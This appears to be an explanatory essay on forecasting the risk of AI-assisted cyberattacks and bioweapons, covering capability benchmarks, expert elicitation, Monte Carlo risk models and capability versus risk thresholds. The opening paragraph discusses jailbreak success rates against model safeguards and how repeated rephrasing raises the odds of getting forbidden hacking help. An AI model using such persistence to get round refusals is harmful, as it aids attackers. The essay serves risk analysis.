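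Safeguards limit access to some of the ability that AISI measured. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra, the more capable model, refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's 8.5% failure rate is still a problem if attackers can keep rephrasing, because ten independent attempts would give them a 59% chance of at least one success unless the company noticed and stopped them. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which should lower that chance. In biology, 89.6% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards on the models they used.

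The last limit on marginal risk is what people could already do unaided. The internet-only group in Hong's trial is one such baseline. A newer trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead used an existing model, Kimi K3, as the baseline and tested whether the developer's new model, Beam, gave novices more help in planning dangerous work. The trial had few participants and involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Even a clear finding of no difference would have shown only that Beam helped novices no more than Kimi K3 did, and both models could still be dangerous.

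### Defenders with the same tools

AI that helps attackers find weaknesses can also help owners find them. Software companies have been releasing fixes at record rates, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. The British government planned a four-week trial of AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

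OpenAI has tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company offered vetted security teams GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, days after it delayed Astra because of Astra's hacking ability. This helps only if defenders repair systems before attackers have an equally good model.

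The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, is less optimistic about the near future. An attack either works or fails, which gives AI agents a clear signal to learn from. Defence has no equally clear measure of success, and a faulty repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action. Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

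These views are compatible if defenders need years to use their advantage and attackers need only months. Suppose AI lets attackers exploit a new weakness within two days instead of 30. A company that takes 20 days to install patches would previously have finished ten days before attackers could strike. Now it would be exposed for 18 days, even though its own security is no worse. If it cut its patching time to one day, it would again fix that weakness before attackers could exploit it.

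### Does human and organisational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and call the technology transformative, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and a more resilient society.

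The biology evidence fits the view that other limits hold danger back fairly well. The models of 2025 beat experts on written tests, but the people using them still had to learn practical skills, and most of them failed. Cybersecurity fits less well, because success at breaking into a network can be checked and the model can do the work itself. GPT-6 Astra did not depend on a company reorganising or a user learning new skills. When AI supplies the missing step, a single release can remove a limit that has held for years.

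The argument also applies less to attackers than to defenders. A hospital has to test repairs, train staff and find money for new equipment before AI improves its security, while a criminal gang has fewer approvals to seek. If organisations change slowly, some defences will arrive late along with AI's other benefits, and risk could rise more steeply for a time. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience is a sensible response to that problem, even if they are wrong about the pace of AI's other effects.

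A forecaster can apply this argument by asking whether AI could remove each limit. Better advice can replace an expert teacher, and an AI agent can replace some of an attacker's skill, but advice cannot replace a controlled material or a supplier's willingness to sell it. Limits that AI cannot remove are a better reason to expect danger to level off, provided that suppliers enforce them.

### How often harm actually happens

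Neither kind of study measures how often real harm occurs. Suppose an AI system gives attackers a 50% chance of breaking into a certain type of network. If two groups a year try, the expected number of break-ins is one, and if 200 try, it is 100. The system would get the same result on a cyber range in both cases.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software originally built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited weaknesses that were already known, and the agency thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The rise therefore came from ordinary attackers working faster and more cheaply, without needing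 anything as capable as the Astra models.

In September, attacks had not risen comparably to the surge in software repairs, and in early November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of weaknesses. This need not contradict the later warning. If a gang that carried out ten attacks a year by hand now carries out the same ten with AI, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to ten but the total stays the same. To estimate marginal risk, a forecaster needs to know how much the total changed and estimate what it would have been without AI.

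Detection also distorts the counts. The NCSC says current tools are noisy and easy to spot but future ones may be stealthier, so recorded attacks could fall while real ones rise. For rare disasters, even perfect records contain little information. Ten years without a particular kind of attack are compatible, at the 95% level, with an average rate of almost 0.3 attacks a year. The yearly chance could have risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the record would almost certainly still show no attacks.

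## How to model the path from capability to risk

Records of rare disasters contain so little information that a forecaster has to estimate the risk from its parts. A risk model describes the stages that would lead to a harm and assigns a number to each. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to such a model. The output is a statement about risk, such as a 5% yearly chance of losses above $1 billion.

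### A procedure with invented numbers

A forecaster can build a simple risk model in five steps:

1. Forecast capability as a range, with a probability for each level. Use several tests that are far from saturated.
2. Write out one harm scenario in detail, including who attacks, what they attack, how they do it and over what period.
3. List the steps that must succeed. Estimate the chance of each at every capability level, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.
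4. Estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the strength of the defences and the damage from a successful attack.
5. Multiply these figures at each capability level, weight the results by the probability of that level, and report the whole distribution.

Suppose the scenario is that criminal groups lock the records of hospitals in one country and demand payment:

| | Low capability | Central | High |
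|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of taking control | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of defeating the backups | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 15 | 134 |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
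| Expected yearly loss | $12 million | $30 million | $336 million |

Each input at the high level is at most 1.75 times its central value, but the expected loss is 11 times its central value because the inputs are multiplied together. The weighted average loss is $102 million, of which $84 million comes from the high level. If hospitals kept better backups that attackers could defeat only 10% of the time at every level, the average would fall to about $18 million with no change in the AI systems.

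Each figure in the table is a guess, so the forecaster should replace it with a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a capability level and one value for every input, then multiplies them. After thousands of runs, the forecaster can report the median loss, the average loss, and the chance that losses exceed $300 million.

### Why the central forecast misleads

The risk at the most likely level of capability can be much lower than the risk calculated over the whole range. In the hospital example, it is $30 million instead of $102 million.

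Using only the central capability forecast can understate risk when risk jumps at a threshold. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 0.1% if AI systems stay below a certain capability and 10% if they pass it. If the chance of passing it is 20%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The central forecast is below the threshold, so using it alone would give a risk of 0.1%.

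A curve that flattens produces the opposite error. The table uses the same capability forecast for both curves, with three equally spaced levels:

| Capability | Probability | Risk, threshold curve | Risk, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Central | 60% | 0.1% | 9% |
| High | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Average risk | | 2.1% | 7.4% |

On the flattening curve, the central forecast gives a risk of 9%. This is higher than the average risk, because capability above the central level would add only one percentage point, whereas capability below it would remove almost nine. The risk at the average capability is guaranteed to equal the average risk only when risk follows a straight line. Jensen's inequality is the general result for curves that bend one way.

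If risk rises sharply at a capability threshold, the risk estimate depends heavily on the unlikely end of the capability forecast. Even a 1% chance of passing the threshold doubles the risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Past extrapolations of capability have been both too high and too low, so forecasters should be reluctant to give any nearby level a probability of zero.

Reporting only the average can also mislead. In the threshold case, the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, not the average of 2.1%. An insurer who must set a price today needs the average, but a developer who can test a system before releasing it should care more about the two separate figures, since the test may show which one applies.

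### The six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of calculation into a formal method. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their six steps are:

1. Choose the scenarios. The modeller combines types of attacker, target and attack. Existing cybersecurity categories give 560 combinations, so the modeller keeps a few that are plausible, have precedents and are likely to change with AI.
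2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from historical records and case studies. A specialist then checks the figures.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. In practice these are benchmarks that have room at the top, that researchers trust, and whose tasks are relevant and can be ranked by difficulty.
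5. Ask experts how AI would change each figure. They estimate its value on the assumption that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and repeat this for about five tasks.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

In the fifth step, the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, then answer again. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

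The simulation combines the steps of an attack according to how they relate. If all of them must succeed, it multiplies their chances of success. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, the attacker's chance of success is at most 30%, by choosing the better route.

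To check that specialists really review the baseline, the team gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong. The specialist objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model divides an attack into up to 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network or moving through it, and measures harm in dollars. The models use two benchmarks as proxies for capability, Cybench, with 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards.

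The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and nine agreed. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The eight simulated scenarios may therefore understate the risk, unless the human experts overstated it.

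In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the estimated drop came from how the experts expressed uncertainty. If a typical attack costs $1 million but one in 50 costs $50 million, the average is about $2 million. An estimator who keeps the typical figure but leaves out the rare expensive attacks halves the estimated average, though the attacks haven't changed.

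No single factor explained most of the risk that AI added across the nine models. The largest factor was sometimes an increase in the number of attackers, sometimes a higher success rate and sometimes greater damage, but never the number of attempts per attacker. The number of groups attacking large infrastructure rose in the models, but there was little sign that ransomware groups would move from small firms to large ones.

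The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard, both of which raise the estimates. They also handle rare, extremely costly attacks poorly, which probably lowers the estimates. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size, and the human estimates for ransomware are the most reliable.

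### Asking experts for the curve

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, gives an example of one of these capability-to-risk curves. It covers one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way in must create and install working malware. The study used 25% as the group's chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. Experts then estimated the chance if the group had an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks no harder than a given one.

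Eleven people accepted the invitation, seven completed all the questions, and the team discarded answers from two who had misread them. The experts worked in two separate groups, and their final answers diverged as the tasks got harder:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 35–45% | 27–28% |
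| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 55–60% | 33% |

Murray and colleagues put the chance at 40% to 65% for a system that could solve all of Cybench, compared with 30% to 35% for the systems available at the time.

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a system that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that contest puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real attacks involve many connected problems. Both groups had the same facts about the AI system but disagreed about what those facts implied, so a more precise benchmark score would not have resolved the disagreement. Discussion also brought estimates closer together within each group. One member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% on the last task in the table after hearing from colleagues who were at 55% and 60%. Only five people gave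 estimates for the last two rows, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The curve doesn't have to rise with every harder task. One expert gave 45% for Network Tools but only 40% for Unbreakable, which took human teams longer, because Unbreakable seemed more tedious than creative.

AI systems have since moved far along this curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench in autumn 2025. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its takeovers of the Zero Energy network aren't Cybench results, but they make it very likely that the best systems can now solve the hardest tasks in the study too. Because the curve ends at the benchmark's hardest tasks, forecasters can't use it to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a far more capable system.

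The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has drawn similar curves for biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. They then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026. The institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

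| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had met the virology condition by matching a top team on the test. Most participants had not expected that until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a condition about long written questions on biological threats. There is no sign that the influenza condition has been met. Hong and colleagues saw nothing close to it in their 2025 trial, and no comparable trial has tested later models.

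Suppose one person holds both median forecasts, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the virology test. They must think AI has at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI has passed, they should raise their forecast to 1.5% unless they have learned something else that reassures them.

Later answers suggest that people did not revise their estimates this way. Some months after o3's result, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about the same risk, using a slightly broader definition of the disaster, and the median was again 0.3%. The two groups were different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. One explanation is that the first group treated the test as a sign of much broader ability, while the second had seen a model pass it without showing that ability. If so, the 1.5% reflected the broader ability experts associated with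 the test more than the effect of the score itself.

A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After they learned the result of Hong's trial and saw one another's forecasts, their median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. They may have converged partly because of the evidence and partly because they didn't want to stand out.

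### Choosing the shape of the curve

Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer AI found higher success rates. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The curve is almost linear, since a straight line between the first and last points gives 0.74% at the 25% success rate, only 0.04 percentage points above the median forecast. That difference is trivial next to the 200-fold disagreement about the level of risk.

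Other risks need other shapes:

| Model | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | risk at two levels of capability | misses thresholds and limits, and eventually gives probabilities above 100% |
| Step | the position of the threshold and the risk on either side | treats a system just below the threshold as safe |
| Logistic | the limit, the steepness and the position of the bend | early data reveal almost nothing about the limit |
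| Multi-step | the chance of every step at each level, and how failures are linked | omits routes to harm, or treats linked steps as independent |

The choice matters little for a short forecast and a great deal for a long one. Suppose the risk of a certain attack was 1% when the best AI system scored 150 on a capability index and 2% when it scored 155. Three of the models can pass through both points. The logistic one here has a limit of 10%, and the multi-step one has ten equally difficult steps whose log-odds rise steadily with the index:

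| Index | Linear | Logistic | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 155 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 160 | 3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 170 | 5% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| 180 | 7% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

At 160, the models differ by less than a percentage point, and no realistic data could show which is right. At 180, the highest forecast is almost three times the lowest. A linear model is therefore good enough when the forecast covers a small range of capability, when no single missing ability is holding attackers back, and when the other inputs are much more uncertain than the shape of the curve.

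If one missing ability blocks an attack, a step function is the better starting point. If materials or suppliers cap the risk, the model needs a limit, which the forecaster should estimate from evidence about them rather than from the early part of the curve. A multi-step model takes the most work but can show which stage of the attack to defend. When the evidence fits more than one shape, the forecaster can run several and report how much their forecasts differ.

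### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly base their safety rules on capability thresholds. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards once a model can take over a well-defended network without help. A risk threshold instead limits the risk of harm directly, for instance by requiring that a model add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack.

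Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can justify such a figure because they know the parts of an aircraft and have long records of how those parts fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI systems.

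A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold, since a company can test a model before releasing it. But the same capability carries a different risk when defences improve or more criminals gain access, so a threshold that was sensible one year may be too strict or too lax the next. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should have a more direct role.

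A government could use the epidemic forecasts to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. Suppose it would accept a yearly risk of at most 0.5%. On Parry's median curve, that corresponds to about 15% of novices completing the core laboratory tasks with AI, halfway between the points for 5% and 25%. The government could then require new safeguards if a trial reached 15%. The same forecasters expected 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they would not expect the safeguards to be required this decade. But someone who puts the starting risk at 1% would say that it is already too high, and no laboratory trial could settle that disagreement.

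Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimates of probability with deterministic rules, which a system must satisfy however unlikely the failure they guard against. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with regulators checking developers' risk models against limits set in advance. Deterministic rules are hard to apply to AI at present, because developers can't trace a model's behaviour to parts they designed. Until they can, a rule that forbids an outcome still depends on a judgement about how likely that outcome is.

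### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

When informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 200, a sceptic can reasonably question whether a median is useful. A precise-looking figure may give officials false confidence, and a company could choose assumptions that make its product look safe.

The usual argument for estimating risk in numbers is that companies and governments have to decide anyway, and releasing a model already implies a judgment that the risk is acceptable. Writing the numbers down lets others see which assumption drives the result. In the malware study, this made it clear that the disagreement was about whether contest puzzles resemble attacks, which words such as "significantly" would have hidden.

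Rough numbers are also enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by between 0.005 and 0.5 percentage points. It would save between $50 million and $5 billion a year on average. If it costs $20 million a year, it is worth buying across the whole range. If it costs $1 billion a year, the decision depends on where in that range the true figure lies. The reply is therefore convincing for cheap safeguards and for comparing one safeguard with another, but much less so for enforcing a limit such as 0.5%.

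In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a list of unsolved problems, drawn from a workshop with 22 experts, that mostly supports this cautious view. One problem is that the inputs to a model tend to move together. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten inputs has 45, so most modellers assume independence. That assumption can greatly change the estimate. Suppose four factors are each equally likely to be half or double their central value. The average of their product is 2.4 times the central estimate if they are independent, but 8 times if they all rise or fall together.

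Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. These models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose which attack to defend against first, but showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound.

Adding steps to a model may make it more realistic but doesn't necessarily help, because each step needs another poorly supported estimate. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, and language models used in their place may share the blind spots of the systems being assessed. The workshop participants favoured using several models with different structures. If the models all rank one safeguard above another, that ranking may be trustworthy even when their dollar figures differ widely. Agreement is less reassuring if all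 the models rely on the same experts or the same benchmark.

They also wanted modellers to record their assumptions and to revise a model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, not only on fixed dates. The cyberattack models show why this matters, because their "current" AI dates from autumn 2025, before any system had completed one of AISI's simulated company networks.

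### Scoring the forecasts

Validation is the hardest of the workshop's problems because the disasters that matter most have not happened. Waiting for them would be dangerous, and even a decade without one would provide little evidence about the yearly risk.

The parts of a forecast are easier to score than the whole. Suppose one risk model implies that 30% of novices will complete a task with AI and another implies 15%. If 18 out of 100 succeed in a trial, the result favours the second model by about 31 to 1. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on the six-step method, plan to register predictions before such trials. Registration matters because a modeller who already knows the result can adjust an assumption to fit it.

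Forecasts given as ranges need a scoring rule that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. One common rule applies when a forecaster is 90% sure that a result will be below some limit. The penalty is a tenth of the distance between the result and the limit if the forecaster is right, and nine-tenths of that distance if the result is above the limit. The AI group in Hong's trial had a success rate of 5.2%. For that result, the penalty would have been 3.5 points with a limit of 40%, about 1 point with a limit of 15%, and 1.1 points with a limit of 4%, which the result exceeded.

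Parry and colleagues scored the ranges forecasters gave for 12 questions about the trial. The best-scoring fifth, 15 people, had a median epidemic forecast of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of this group's forecasts ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%. The people who best predicted the trial therefore still disagreed widely about the larger risk, perhaps because that risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well others would respond.

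Real attacks offer another test. One of the ransomware models implies that, once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks in which it both locks and steals a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If criminals gain access to such systems and these attacks don't increase, the model needs revision. The test requires care because defences and criminals' habits will change over the same period. A forecaster should state in advance which AI systems count, how soon the increase should appear, and how large it would have to be.
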